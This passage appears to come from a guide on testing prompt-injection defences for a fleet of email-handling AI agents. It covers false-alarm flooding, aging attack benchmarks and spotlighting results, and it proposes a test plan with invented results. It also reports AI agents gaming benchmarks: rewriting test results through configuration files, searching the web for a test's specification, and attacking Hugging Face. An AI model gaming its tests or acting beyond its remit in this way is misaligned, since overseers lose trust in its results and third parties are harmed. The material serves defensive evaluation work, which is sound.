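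The false-alarm limit fails for a similar reason. An attacker can send harmless emails written to trigger the detectors, and none of the 485 runs included such emails. The false alarms can lead reviewers to stop reading alarms, or can use up a limited resource, such as Parallax's 100 judgements a day, before the real attack.

### Why old tests flatter a defence

Attacks that worked on last year's models often fail on this year's, so a defence can score well without stopping anything. Fokou's live models refused every attack. In Rassul and Rashid's tests, the benchmark's attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time on an undefended GPT-5-mini and 1.8% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, or about nine times in 512 runs. A detector that caught all nine could still miss up to 28% of successful attacks, by the same calculation as before.

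An operator should therefore first check how many attacks succeed without the defence. If almost none do, the operator needs stronger attacks, a more compliant model, or a script in place of the model.

Findings about defences also go out of date. Spotlighting puts markers around outside text and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Its inventors reported that it halved successful attacks on GPT-3.5. When Rassul and Rashid tested one version of it on four newer models, the attack success rate fell from 1.8% to 0.2% on Llama, stayed the same on two models, and rose from 10.0% to 13.3% on GPT-4o-mini.

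Abdelnabi and colleagues write about benchmarks for agents that do security work, such as finding flaws in software, but much of their advice also applies to testing a fleet's defences. They note that researchers used some intrusion-detection datasets from the 1990s for over a decade, though these were obsolete within two years of release. They would prefer benchmarks to work like a consumer price index, with a basket of tasks that is updated as the world changes. Another problem with old public benchmarks is that developers may train models on them or on their format.

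Agents can also cheat on tests. In one audit, agents achieved 100% exploitation rates on well-known benchmarks, using tricks such as rewriting test results through configuration files. Other agents, after processing about 30 million tokens, recognised that they were taking a test and searched the web for its specification. OpenAI's agents went much further and attacked Hugging Face. A company that uses AI agents as its red team therefore has to keep the scoring program and the answers where those agents can't reach them. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend planting canary values among the answers, so that an agent that repeats one shows that it has seen them.

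Their last concern is that an agent or an LLM judge may respond differently to the same input on different runs, while many benchmarks report only one run or an average. If a judge misses a particular attack one time in ten, a single run will probably record it as caught, but an attacker who sends the email ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. They advise repeating each test and reporting the worst results and the spread along with the average.

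### A test plan for the mail fleet

The company first builds a sealed copy of the fleet with the same models, rules and detectors and a table of invented customers. It counts a joint miss when customer data reaches an outside address, or any other irreversible harm occurs, before a layer stops it. It then freezes the rules and gives the final test cases to people who had no part in writing them.

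1. **Scripted hijacking.** A script that always obeys the attacker replaces one agent at a time. When it replaces the reader, it passes the attacker's demand to the planner in a normal-looking summary. When it replaces the tool agent, it sends harmful calls straight to the tool gate, as in Fokou's method. The company runs 3,000 different cases, 750 for each of the four agents.
2. **Removal.** The company switches off each layer in turn, along with shared services such as the identity service, and repeats 300 of the cases.
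3. **Ordinary mail.** The fleet processes 3,000 genuine past emails that staff have checked for attacks, including messages that discuss prompt injection.
4. **Red team.** Outside testers get the full rules, copies of the detectors and ten working days to get the invented table out.
5. **Planted emails.** Twice a month, at irregular hours, someone sends the live fleet a hostile email that can only expose invented records.

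The results below are made up, but the limits follow from them.

| Test | Result | What the company could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted hijacking | No joint misses in 3,000 cases | For cases like these, joint misses are below 0.1% overall and below 0.4% for any one hijacked agent |
| Removal | With the tool gate off, 40 of 300 cases succeed | The gate is the only protection against about 13% of these cases |
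| Ordinary mail | 2 false alarms in 3,000 emails | False alarms are below about 0.2%, or two a day at 1,000 emails a day |
| Red team | The table leaves on day six, through an approved supplier's mailbox | A skilled, fully informed attacker may need no more than six days |
| Planted emails | 22 of 24 in a year raise an alarm | The live fleet detects at least 76% of emails like these |

The first line has two limits because an attacker can choose which agent to hijack. The 0.1% limit applies when attacks are spread evenly across the four agents, but if an attacker always targets the reader, the defence has passed only 750 relevant tests.

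The red team's success is consistent with the 3,000 cases without a miss, because nobody had thought to include a supplier's mailbox among them. The company can close that route and add it to the test set, but it can't claim that a skilled attacker would need longer than six days until a new team has tried.

The company should repeat the first three tests whenever it changes a model or a rule, and replace some of the cases each quarter. Scripted hijacking stays useful longer than tests on live models, because a script still carries out the attack after newer models have been trained to refuse it. Its cases still go out of date as the fleet gains new tools.

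The planted emails also make a period without real alarms more informative. At a detection rate of 76%, two real attacks would both go undetected about 6% of the time, and three about 1.4% of the time. After a year without a real alarm, the company could conclude that it had probably received no more than two hostile emails of the kind it plants. It could not draw a similar conclusion about messages from a supplier's hijacked mailbox unless it had planted some of those too.
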